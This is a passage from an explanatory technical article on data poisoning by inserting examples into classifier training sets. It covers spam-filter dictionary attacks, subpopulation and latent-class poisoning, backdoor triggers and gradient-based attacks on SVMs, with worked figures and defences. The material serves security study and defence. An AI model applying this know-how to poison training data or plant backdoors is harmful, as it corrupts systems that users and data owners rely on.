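# Data poisoning by inserting synthetic examples into a classifier's training set

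## What an insertion attack is and what it can achieve

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into dogs and parrots. A training algorithm derives the sorting rule from examples labeled with the right answer, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the rule. Data poisoning is the deliberate abuse of that influence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

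In an insertion attack, the attacker adds new labelled examples (poisoned examples) to a classifier's training set and leaves the existing ones unchanged. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a firm that wants to cut a rival off from the rival's customers. The firm floods a customer with spam that contains the rival's name, but doesn't tamper with the customer's spam filter or older mail. The filter trains on the new spam, learns to associate the name with spam, and discards the rival's genuine offers.

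### How training produces a decision boundary

Much of the theory uses a simple set-up, which *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes for two classes. Each example has a list of numbers *x*, called its features (for an email, perhaps the count of each word), and a label *y*, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds the results to get a score, θᵀ*x*, and outputs the sign of that score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero, which is a single value with one feature, a line with two, and a flat surface with more.

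Training means choosing the weights θ. A loss function measures how badly given weights fit one example. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y*θᵀ*x*). For an example with label +1, the loss is 0 if the score is 2, 0.5 if the score is 0.5, and 4 if the score is −3, which is well on the wrong side. The training algorithm searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over all the examples, usually with an extra penalty on large weights.

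Two properties of this procedure help an attacker. The average counts every example equally, whoever supplied it. The hinge loss also keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a single extreme example can raise the average loss more than many ordinary ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily if the defender trains on all the data received.

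*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) defines a poisoning attack as one in which the adversary adds *m* poisoned examples, *D*ₚ, to the clean training data, *D*. Training then minimises the loss over *D* ∪ *D*ₚ instead of over *D* alone. The attacker influences the model's weights only through the choice of those *m* examples.

### Adding, as against relabelling, altering or deleting

Inserting new examples into a training set takes less access than other ways of poisoning it. Swapping the labels on existing examples, changing their features slightly, or removing the ones that determine the classifier's boundary all require write access to data the defender already holds. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, study insertion because changing existing data would require breaking into the defender's database, whereas a defender who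 gathers data from several sources, some of them untrusted, will take in new examples without any break-in. Steinhardt and colleagues make the same point about systems that constantly collect product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims. Often an ordinary user account is enough. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes the ability to add a small amount of data once, with no further part in training, as a weak assumption. Security researchers value weak assumptions because more people can carry out an attack that requires little.

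An attacker cannot always add examples, though. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) contrasts an insertion model, in which the attacker controls a few examples completely, with an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any example but only by a limited amount. It illustrates the alteration model with a detector that monitors network traffic volumes. Each data point there is a slice of time, so an attacker cannot insert an extra one but can send additional traffic to shift the existing points. Data owners are in a similar position when they perturb their own pictures before publishing them, hoping to make them useless for training.

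This distinction matters when reading the literature because the usual definitions blur it. NIST's definition covers both inserting and modifying samples, and the insertion model of Huang and colleagues also allows replacing existing points. An attacker who can only insert examples has a disadvantage that other attackers don't, because all the clean examples remain, correctly labelled, and limit how far the attacker can move the decision boundary. Some attacks on neural networks avoid this by perturbing the entire training set, so their results are weak evidence of what someone who contributes 3% of the data could do.

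Insertion attackers also differ in how much of an example they control. In the strongest version, they invent both the features and the label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups wholly fabricated samples with attacks that change inputs and labels together. Often, though, the attacker doesn't choose the label. In NIST's example of malware classification, an attacker can submit a file to a shared platform, but anti-virus signatures or another outside process decide its label. Such an attacker needs clean-label examples, whose labels look correct to a human reader. Attackers may also be limited in which class they can add examples to. Huang and colleagues judged it hard to trick users of a personal spam filter into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to trick them into marking an odd-looking message as spam, so they designed their attack to use the second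 mistake.

### Three goals

An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the classifier's error across ordinary inputs. Security researchers call this an availability attack because people tend to stop using a system that makes too many errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a spammer who wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off and sees the advertisements. Such an attack rotates or shifts the whole decision boundary. According to NIST, the defender can usually detect it by monitoring standard performance measures.

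In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel one chosen input, or a small chosen group, without affecting anything else. In an illustration by Cinà and colleagues, nearly all dogs and parrots are still classified correctly, but the boundary now has a pocket around one particular dog, which the classifier labels a parrot. This takes little skill if the attacker controls labels, because they can simply insert several examples with the desired wrong label, as NIST describes. For this reason, most research on targeted attacks assumes clean labels. Because overall accuracy stays high, the defender has no obvious warning, and NIST calls these attacks notoriously challenging to defend against.

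A backdoor attack makes the classifier err only on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses, such as a yellow sticker on a road sign. The poisoned examples teach the classifier to associate the trigger with a class. The attacker must also have access to the input at the time of use, to add the trigger. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs control over both training and test data. The attacker can reuse the trigger, since it works on any input it is added to.

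Huang and colleagues treat the specificity of an attack as a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate. An attack on a subpopulation, such as every customer in one age group, falls between the two. Attackers can also use poisoning to extract private information about other people's training data. *Truth Serum* studies this harm, which is different from misclassification.

### What the attacker knows

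*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies attackers by what they know about the clean training data, the model (its parameters, training algorithm and settings) and the test inputs. A white-box attacker knows all of this, and a black-box attacker knows almost none of it. NIST uses "gray-box" for the wide range in between.

Koh and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nearly everything, including the clean training set, the defender's training procedure and even the test set. They concede that a real attacker might lack some of this knowledge, but defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on its enemies' ignorance. Huang and colleagues accept the principle but caution that assuming an omniscient attacker may make the analysis overly pessimistic. A figure from such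 a white-box experiment is therefore a worst case, suitable for testing a defence but a poor forecast of what an outsider with an account will achieve.

Attacks are usually less effective or less efficient when the attacker knows less. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test set, which is often proprietary. They report that existing attacks based on the training data alone are weak and often fail against deep neural networks. Attackers commonly make up for missing knowledge with a surrogate model. They collect similar data, train the surrogate on it, compute poisoned examples against it and hope that these also work on the victim's model. Some attacks need very little knowledge. An attacker who knew only the victim's language could attack the spam filter that Huang and colleagues studied by sending messages containing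 every word in a dictionary of that language. An attacker who knew more about the victim's mail could get at least the same effect with fewer words. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes a backdoor attacker with close to the least possible knowledge, who supplies the data for a single class and sees neither the other suppliers' data nor anything of the model or its training.

### Budget, test error and success rate

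The poisoning budget ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 10,000 clean examples and ε = 0.03, the attacker inserts 300. The poisoned share of the combined set is ε/(1 + ε), or about 2.9% here. Some papers report that share instead. The difference is small at ε = 0.03, but at ε = 0.5 the share is only a third.

The measure of damage for indiscriminate attacks is test error, the proportion of new examples that the classifier gets wrong. With ε = 0.03, Koh and colleagues raised the test error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews, despite filters meant to remove suspicious examples. The damage depends on the dataset as well as the budget. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that was given the true centre of each class. On two image datasets, none of the attacks they considered pushed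 the error above 4%, even at ε = 0.3, but on the film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised it from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more room to get past the filter.

The measure for a targeted or backdoor attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. Test error is nearly useless here because these attacks are designed to barely change it. The success rate still needs to be reported with the error on ordinary inputs, because a classifier that gave every input the attacker's label would have a perfect success rate even though anyone using it would notice the fault.

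### A worked example

A classifier with one feature can be worked out by hand. Suppose the training set has 100 clean points in a lower class with mean −1 and 100 in an upper class with mean +1. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and future inputs follow normal distributions with the same means and standard deviation. Training computes the mean of each class and places the boundary halfway between them, at 0. An upper-class input is misclassified if it falls below 0, which is one standard deviation below its class mean. This happens to 15.9% of upper-class inputs, and by symmetry the lower class has the same error rate.

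An attacker inserts five points at +10, labelled as the lower class. The budget is 5/200, or 2.5%. The mean of the lower class becomes (100 × (−1) + 5 × 10)/105, about −0.48, and the midpoint between that and +1 is about 0.26. An upper-class input is now misclassified if it is below 0.26. The table gives the resulting errors for this and some other insertions, all labelled as the lower class.

| Inserted points | Boundary | Upper-class error | Lower-class error | Average error |
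|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 at +1 | 0.05 | 17.0% | 14.7% | 15.9% |
| 5 at +3 | 0.10 | 18.3% | 13.7% | 16.0% |
| 15 at +3 | 0.26 | 23.0% | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| 5 at +10 | 0.26 | 23.0% | 10.3% | 16.7% |

How far the boundary moves depends on both the number of inserted points and their position, so an attacker can use fewer points by placing them farther out. Inserting *m* points at position *v* moves the boundary by *m*(*v* + 1)/(2(100 + *m*)). Five typical upper-class points with the wrong label, at +1, barely move it. Fifteen points at +3 move it about as far as five at +10. If the classifier accepts any value, one point at +201 moves the boundary to +1, where it misclassifies half of the upper class.

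The average error hides most of this effect. With five points at +10, the upper class has seven more errors per hundred inputs, but the lower class has between five and six fewer, so the average rises by only 0.8 percentage points. The average rises so little because the boundary at 0 had the lowest average error, and near a minimum a small shift trades errors between the classes at nearly equal rates. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, chance alone moves the measured average by about 1.2 points, so a defender who watches only that figure would probably miss the attack. Measuring the error of each class separately would reveal it. An attacker who only wanted a single upper-class input at 0.2 to be misclassified has succeeded completely, because the classifier got it right before the attack and now gets it wrong.

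Limiting feature values reduces the damage. If the defender accepts nothing above 3, the same five points move the boundary to 0.10 instead of 0.26, but the defender also rejects about 2% of honest upper-class points. Steinhardt and colleagues call the examples that a defender lets through the feasible set, and the attacker has to choose from it. A limit on each feature protects less when there are many features. In the spam filter that Huang and colleagues attacked, each feature recorded only whether a word was present, so no single feature could take an extreme value. But a message could contain any number of words, and their attack messages included dictionaries of up to 90,000 words.

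## Poisoned examples made by simple rules

Many insertion attacks need no optimisation. The attacker follows a fixed rule, such as copying a real example and giving it the wrong label, without calculating how the inserted examples will affect training. How well the rule works depends largely on how many clean examples contradict the inserted ones.

### The dictionary attack

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) first described an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that users retrained regularly on the mail they received. Huang and colleagues later used the attack as a case study. The attacker sends messages containing a dictionary of ordinary words. The filter trains on them as spam, and legitimate mail that uses the same words starts to look like spam. The attacker controls the body of each message but not the headers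 or the label. The "spam" label is correct because the messages are unsolicited, so a person checking the labels would find nothing to fix.

SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(*w*) = N_H · N_S(*w*) / (N_H · N_S(*w*) + N_S · N_H(*w*))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set. N_S(*w*) and N_H(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. If *s* is the share of spam that contains the word and *h* is the share of legitimate mail that does, the formula simplifies to *s*/(*s* + *h*). The score is above 0.5 when the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail.

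Suppose the training set holds 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages, and the attacker inserts 50 dictionary messages, a budget of 2.5%. A word found in 100 legitimate and 5 spam messages starts with a score of 0.005/(0.005 + 0.1) = 0.05. After the attack, 55 of 1,050 spam messages contain the word, and its score rises to 0.34. A word found in 10 legitimate messages and no spam starts with a score of 0. After the attack, 50 of 1,050 spam messages contain it, compared with 1% of legitimate messages, and its score rises to 0.83. The table also includes a more common word and a rarer one, and gives the number of insertions needed to raise each word's score above 0.5.

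| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after 50 insertions | Insertions needed to pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 401 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 106 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 2 |

Rare words flip first because the 50 messages add the same count to every word in the dictionary, and a rare word has little legitimate use to set against it. After the attack, at least 4.8% of spam contains each dictionary word, so any word that appears in less than 4.8% of legitimate mail now counts as evidence of spam. (SpamBayes also pulls each score towards a preset value, most strongly for words it has rarely seen. This changes the scores in the example very little.)

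The filter scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, those furthest from 0.5, using a standard statistical test. It labels the message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Suppose the filter uses ten words, five found in 100 legitimate messages and five found in 10. The attack raises the message's score from nearly 0 to about 0.77, so the filter labels it unsure. If all ten words are found in only 10 legitimate messages, the attack raises the score to 0.99 and the filter labels the message spam.

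Huang and colleagues point out that word frequencies have a long tail, so a typical email is quite likely to contain several rare words, even though any particular rare word is unlikely to appear. An attacker who poisons all the rare words doesn't need to predict which ones the next email will contain.

In the main experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They inserted 101 messages, 1% of the resulting training set, each containing the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet discussion posts. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage, because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

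Nelson and colleagues show that adding a word to the attack message doesn't change the other words' scores, and that raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. If the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, the best attack message therefore contains every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation.

The attacker needs to know only the victim's language and that the filter will train on the messages. An attacker who knows more can try to block one particular email by filling the attack messages with words it is likely to contain. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. They inserted 300 attack messages into a training set of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target email's words changed the filter's classification of that email in 60% of cases, though they tested only 20 targets.

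The dictionary attack can be detected by the size of its messages. When they made up 2% of the training set, they held more than six times as many words as all the clean mail. The attack can also be detected by the damage each message does. In a small trial, Nelson and colleagues caught every dictionary message by testing the filter with and without it. The same test missed the focused attack, which targets an email that hasn't arrived yet. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from a single message. He added that a similar attack had been published in 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers use it.

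### Mislabelled copies of real examples

The dictionary attack exploits a classifier that scores each word separately. A more general rule is to copy real examples, give the copies wrong labels and insert them. Researchers call this label flipping, but they also use that name for changing labels already in the training set. *Fragile Giants* (2024), for instance, defines a label-flipping attack as a transformation of the training data. An attacker who only inserts examples leaves the correctly labelled originals in place, so the copies have to outweigh them.

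Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive a formula for backdoor attacks that also describes this contest. It assumes a classifier flexible enough to learn the true proportions of the labels at every point, and inserted examples that all carry the same label *t*. Let *p* be the density of clean examples around some input (roughly, the share of them that resemble it), *q* the density of inserted examples around it, and *c* the probability that a clean example there has label *t*. Written in terms of the poisoning budget ε, the trained classifier's probability for *t* is

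(*p* · *c* + ε · *q*) / (*p* + ε · *q*)

Suppose the attacker distributes the copies like the clean data, so that *q* = *p*. With ε = 0.01, an input that had no chance of receiving label *t* now receives it with probability 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones by a hundred to one, so the classifier's decision doesn't change. A linear classifier is less flexible than the formula assumes, but scattered copies had little effect on it either. In the previous section's one-feature example, five typical upper-class points with the wrong label hardly moved the boundary.

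This attacker needs some real examples and control over the labels, but no knowledge of the model. Each copy is visibly mislabelled, so a person who reads the examples will notice.

### Mislabelled examples from one subpopulation

The same copies do far more harm when they all come from one small group. If the group makes up 1% of the clean data and the attacker draws every copy from it, *q* is 100 times *p* inside the group. With ε = 0.01, the probability of the wrong label there rises from 1% to 50%. Outside the group, *q* is zero, so the label probabilities don't change.

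*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* tests this idea on neural networks. The attacker never sees the training set but has a separate sample from the same source. They choose a group from that sample, either by recorded attributes, such as age and race, or by clustering. To cluster, the attacker trains a network and sorts the examples into 100 groups for which its last layer computes similar numbers. They draw examples from the chosen group, give them all the same wrong label and insert them into the training set.

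The paper measures the rise in error on new members of the group to test whether the attack generalises beyond the inserted examples. When the attacker inserted as many examples as the group had clean ones, the error of large networks on the five worst-hit groups rose by an average of 62 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The rise was 39 points for a network that classified photographs of faces by gender, and 13 points for one that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. On inputs outside the group, the error rose by only 1.3, 2.9 and 0.5 points respectively. The attack on the face classifier used an average of 38 inserted examples, compared with 7,000 clean ones.

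These results are for the worst-hit groups, picked out after the experiment, so they apply to an attacker who can choose the easiest target. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group may do less well. Groups defined by recorded attributes were usually harder to attack than the clusters. For example, one classifier used census-type data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker inserted two poisoned examples for every clean example from that group.

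Although the rule is simple, it also works much better when the attacker knows the design of the victim's model. The attacks above found their clusters with a network of the same design as the victim's. When the attacker used a different design on CIFAR-10, the average damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from 62 points to 16. The attack can still work without knowledge of the design, as *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* argues, but it loses about three-quarters of its effect.

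The paper also proves a limit on defence. Suppose the data consists of *k* separate groups and the learning algorithm labels each group using only that group's examples. The smallest group then holds at most *n*/*k* of the *n* clean examples, so an attacker who inserts that many mislabelled examples can at least match the clean ones. Any such algorithm then has less than an even chance of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data. With 50,000 examples in 100 groups, 500 insertions are always enough. Real networks don't fit this description exactly. In the experiments, accuracy never fell to zero for any group, even when the inserted examples outnumbered the clean ones two to one. The theorem also doesn't account for a person inspecting the examples, who can tell which of two conflicting labels is right.

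Measuring accuracy separately for the affected group would reveal the attack, but only if the defender had thought of that group and collected trustworthy examples of it. A common remedy is to remove the examples that the classifier fits worst, but this can remove clean examples and keep the inserted ones. In an illustration with 20 clean and 30 inserted examples in a group, the classifier learned the wrong label, so the filter flagged the clean examples as poisoned.

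### A class that the classifier doesn't know

If the attacker picks a kind of input that the clean data doesn't contain, no correct examples contradict the poisoned ones. In the formula, *p* is then zero and the probability of the attacker's label is 1, however small the budget. In practice, the network still needs enough examples to learn what the new kind of input looks like.

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes a latent-class attack, in which the attacker inserts examples of something outside the classifier's fixed list of classes, all labelled as one of the listed classes. The network learns to treat the unlisted class as a variety of the listed one. The paper suggests that this could defeat an access control system by teaching it to treat an unknown category of person as authorised. The attacker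 adds nothing to the input at the time of use, because an ordinary member of the unlisted class is enough to cause the error.

The researchers tested the attack on data with ten classes. They removed one class from the list of labels and relabelled its training images as one of the other nine, repeating this for all 90 possible pairs. On CIFAR-10, the networks gave the attacker's label to 93.4% of new images from the removed class. Some of these images would have received that label without the attack, because the classifier had to choose one of the nine remaining labels. Averaged over all 90 pairs, that share is exactly one in nine, or about 11%, so the attack accounts for most of the 93.4%. On a harder ten-class set of photographs drawn from TinyImageNet, the success rate was 77.2%.

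Accuracy on the nine listed classes barely changed, at 93.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.5% for clean networks, and 72.6% on the harder set compared with 74.0%. A standard test set contains no members of the unlisted class, so it can't show how the network classifies them.

The budget in these experiments was large. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attacker inserted 5,000 images alongside 45,000 clean ones, a budget of 11%. Half of the images under the target label therefore belonged to another class. The results show that a network will learn to assign an unlisted class to the target label when trained on many examples, but they don't show how few examples would be enough.

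The attacker needs to know the list of classes, have examples of something outside those classes, and control the labels. They don't need the clean data or the model. The attack is obvious to anyone who looks through the training images, because a frog labelled as a truck is plainly wrong. Detecting it from the trained network alone is much harder, and two existing backdoor detectors did little or no better than chance.

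### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor attacker can target inputs of every kind, while a latent-class attacker is limited to one kind. The backdoor attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, that no clean example contains, so no clean example contradicts the poisoned labels. Typically, the attacker takes real examples from various classes, adds the trigger to each, labels them all with the target class and inserts them into the training set. Every training example with the trigger then has the same label, so the trigger predicts that label perfectly.

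The linear classifier from the previous section shows why training learns to use the trigger. We add a feature that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The attacker takes an example from class −1 that has a score of −2, adds the trigger and labels it +1. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 + 2), or 3. Training could reduce this loss by changing the weights of the ordinary features, but that would worsen the fit to clean examples. Raising the trigger's weight from 0 to 3 instead brings the poisoned example's score to +1 and its loss to 0. The loss on clean examples doesn't change, because their trigger feature is 0. Only the usual penalty on large weights discourages this solution.

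After training, the trigger adds 3 to the score of any input that carries it. An input with a score of −2.9 changes class when the attacker adds the trigger, while inputs without the trigger get the same scores as before. A backdoor can therefore have a high success rate without changing the test error. With ordinary mislabelled copies, the classifier can't fit the wrong labels without losing some accuracy on similar clean examples.

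A neural network has no ready-made feature for the trigger, so it must learn to detect the trigger pattern. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that networks do this readily. They built backdoored classifiers for handwritten digits and US street signs that performed normally on the user's own data but failed on inputs the attacker chose. Their attacker had more power than an attacker who can only insert examples, because the customer in their scenario paid the attacker to train the network and so gave the attacker control of the whole process.

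Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker could plant a backdoor just by inserting examples, without knowing the model or the training set. One of their triggers was a pair of glasses blended into photographs of faces. In the training images, each affected pixel was 20% glasses and 80% original photograph, so people would find the glasses hard to notice. When attacking the trained network, the attacker used a much more visible version of the same glasses. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as for a network trained on clean data.

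The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the pattern. Black-framed glasses required ten times as many as purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate. Black frames are presumably harder to learn because they cover less of the face and resemble glasses that people wear in clean photographs. Chen and colleagues also tried real reading glasses with red frames, since an attacker facing a camera can't edit the image.

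The attacker in these early attacks needs access to later inputs and control over the labels of the inserted examples. Those labels can reveal the attack because they are wrong, as when a photograph of one person carries another person's name. The trigger can also reveal it because it is identical in every poisoned example. A defender who finds one of these examples can search for the rest, and some backdoor detectors look for such a shared pattern.

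Researchers later replaced the visible patch with subtler changes, such as a slight warping of the whole image, and then removed the shared pattern by computing a different trigger for each image. Wang and colleagues used a neural network, called a generator, to produce a faint alteration specific to each image, with a cap on how much any pixel can change. The attacker runs the same generator on later inputs to activate the backdoor. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on four image datasets when the defender took no countermeasures. In their experiments, the poisoned images replaced clean ones rather than being added to them, but the formula depends only on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so the same principle applies to insertion.

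The formula also explains how a backdoor can work when no two triggers look alike. The altered images need to share a region of the network's feature space where clean images are scarce. If altered images are 1,000 times as dense as clean ones there, a budget of 1% gives the target label a probability of 10/11, or 91%, even for inputs that a clean classifier would never put in that class. Where altered images are only a hundredth as dense as clean ones, the same budget adds about 0.01 percentage points to the target label's probability, and ordinary inputs keep their labels. The generator is trained to produce this separation, so the attack is no longer a simple rule. The attacker must train both a generator and a clean classifier, and needs data similar to the victim's. A person comparing the poisoned images would find no common mark, but each image would still look like its original class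 and be labeled as another.

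## Computing the most damaging examples for linear classifiers

An attacker who knows the training procedure can calculate how poisoned examples will change the classifier and choose the most damaging ones, rather than picking examples by a simple rule and hoping they have the intended effect.

### The attacker's problem

Let θ̂ be the weights that the defender gets by training on *D* ∪ *D*ₚ, the clean and poisoned examples together. The attacker wants θ̂ to perform badly on held-out data, *D*ᵥ, a separate sample of the inputs that the classifier will meet in use. Writing *L* for the loss, the attacker's problem is to

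maximise *L*(θ̂; *D*ᵥ) over *D*ₚ, where θ̂ minimises *L*(θ; *D* ∪ *D*ₚ),

with at most ε|*D*| poisoned examples, all from the feasible set. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second one, here the defender's training. Researchers still use this formulation, for instance in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026). The attacker maximises the loss because the error rate changes in jumps. Moving a poisoned example slightly usually leaves every prediction as it was, so the error rate gives no hint about which way to move it.

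One difficulty is that the attacker has to retrain the classifier to evaluate each candidate set of poisoned examples, because the examples affect the held-out loss only through θ̂. The spam dataset that Koh and colleagues attacked has 4,137 training emails with 5,116 word counts each. A budget of 3% allows 124 poisoned emails, so the attacker has to choose more than 600,000 word counts.

The other difficulty is that the problem is non-convex. A search that always moves uphill can stop at a peak far below the highest one. This happens even with one feature. Take the 200 clean points of the first section's worked example, with class means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1. Fix the boundary at 0, so that the classifier outputs the sign of θ*x*, and train it with the squared loss, ½(θ*x* − *y*)², because the solution is then a simple fraction. On clean data, θ = 200/400 = 0.5. If the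 attacker inserts ten copies of a point at position *v* with label +1, a budget of 5%, training gives

θ = (200 + 10*v*) / (400 + 10*v*²).

The table shows the results for some positions between −30 and 30, which we take as the feasible set.

| Position *v* | θ | Held-out loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −0.011 | 0.511 | 84.1% |
| −10 | 0.071 | 0.434 | 15.9% |
| −1 | 0.463 | 0.251 | 15.9% |
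| 1 | 0.512 | 0.250 | 15.9% |
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.332 | 15.9% |
| 30 | 0.053 | 0.450 | 15.9% |

The attacker's best position is −30, where θ turns negative and every prediction flips. An uphill search that starts at −1 reaches it. A search that starts at 3 moves right and stops at 30, which raises the loss to 0.450 but causes no extra errors. One that starts between 0 and 2 stops near 1, where the poisoned points have almost no effect. Loss is also an imperfect stand-in for error in this example, since losses of 0.450 and 0.511 correspond to very different error rates.

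### Moving one point uphill

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked the support vector machine (SVM), which in its linear form is a classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Their method moves a single poisoned point in small steps, each in the direction that raises the held-out loss fastest. They used the structure of the SVM's solution to find this direction without retraining for every possible move.

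An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its training points, θ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Each coefficient αᵢ lies between 0 and a constant *C*, which the defender sets. If a point's label *y* times its score is above 1, the point is classified correctly and lies outside the margin, so its coefficient is 0 and it has no influence on the weights. If the product is below 1, the coefficient is *C*. If it is exactly 1, the point lies on the margin and its coefficient can take any value from 0 to *C*.

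When the poisoned point moves by a tiny amount, the points on the margin must stay on it for the solution to remain optimal. This gives one linear equation for each margin point, and the SVM's balance condition, Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, gives one more. The unknowns are the changes in the margin points' coefficients and in the classifier's offset (a constant added to every score), so there are as many equations as unknowns. The attacker solves them to find how the boundary shifts, then uses that to calculate how the loss on the held-out data changes.

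The full attack runs as follows:

1. Copy a clean point from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the point raises the held-out loss fastest.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction and update the SVM.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each image has 784 pixels, and the SVM trained on 100 images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an ordinary digit given the wrong label, so the initial error was the error from flipping a label alone. The final error was much higher. The changes to the images were partly interpretable. For example,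 the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

These results come from individual runs on a very small training set, where one image is 1% of the clean data. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many random training sets, the error grew steadily with the number of points but varied a lot between runs.

The calculation holds only while no point joins or leaves the margin, so the steps have to be tiny. The attack can also stall if the poisoned point moves to where it is correctly classified and outside the margin. Its coefficient then drops to 0, and moving it has no effect on the boundary, so the search has no direction to follow. With a linear SVM, the error can keep rising as the point moves away from the data, so the attacker has to limit how far it can go. In a two-dimensional test, the point ended up in a corner of the permitted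 box.

### The influence-function gradient

Other classifiers have no margin points to track, but if the loss is smooth, the attacker can get the same information from its derivatives. Let *N* be the total number of training examples, clean and poisoned. The gradient of the held-out loss with respect to the features *x̃* of one poisoned example is

∂*L*/∂*x̃* = −(1/*N*) · *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *M*.

- *g* is the gradient of the held-out loss with respect to the weights. It gives the change in the weights that would hurt the defender most.
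- *M* is the derivative, with respect to *x̃*, of the poisoned example's own gradient. Each training example pulls the weights in some direction, and *M* describes how this pull changes when the example moves.
- *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the other examples and the penalty resist a change in the weights. Where the training loss is nearly flat, *H* is small, its inverse is large, and a slight pull moves the weights a long way.

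In the one-feature example with the poisoned points at −1, *g* is −0.073, *H* is 1.95 and *M* is −1.93, which gives a gradient of about −0.0003 for each point. The gradient is negative, so the attacker should move the points left, towards the best position.

Koh and colleagues call this method the influence attack, after the influence functions from which the formula comes. They leave out the factor 1/*N*, which affects only the length of the steps. In each round, the attacker trains the classifier, calculates *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹ once, moves every poisoned example along its gradient, and returns any that have left the feasible set to the nearest point inside it. Labels have no gradient, so the attacker fixes them at the start and tries different proportions of the two classes. Word counts must be whole numbers, so the attacker first solves the problem with fractional counts allowed and then rounds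 them at random. For example, a count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so its expected value is still 2.3.

Computing *H*⁻¹ takes the most work. With 5,116 features, the Hessian has about 26 million entries. With the 89,527 features of the film review dataset that Koh and colleagues also attacked, it would have about 8 billion, and they found that dataset too large for the influence attack. They reduced the computation by using many copies of two distinct points, one per class, which a theorem allows for SVMs and logistic regression. The attack remained slow, and it can still stop at a poor local maximum.

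### Choosing the weights first

The bilevel problem becomes much easier if the attacker first chooses the weights the defender should learn, and then only has to find examples that make training produce them. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, credit Mei and Zhu (2015) with introducing such target parameters into poisoning attacks. Koh and colleagues developed the idea into a fast method, the KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for optimality.

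When the loss is convex, training settles on the weights at which all the gradients cancel. The target parameters θ* are therefore what the defender learns if

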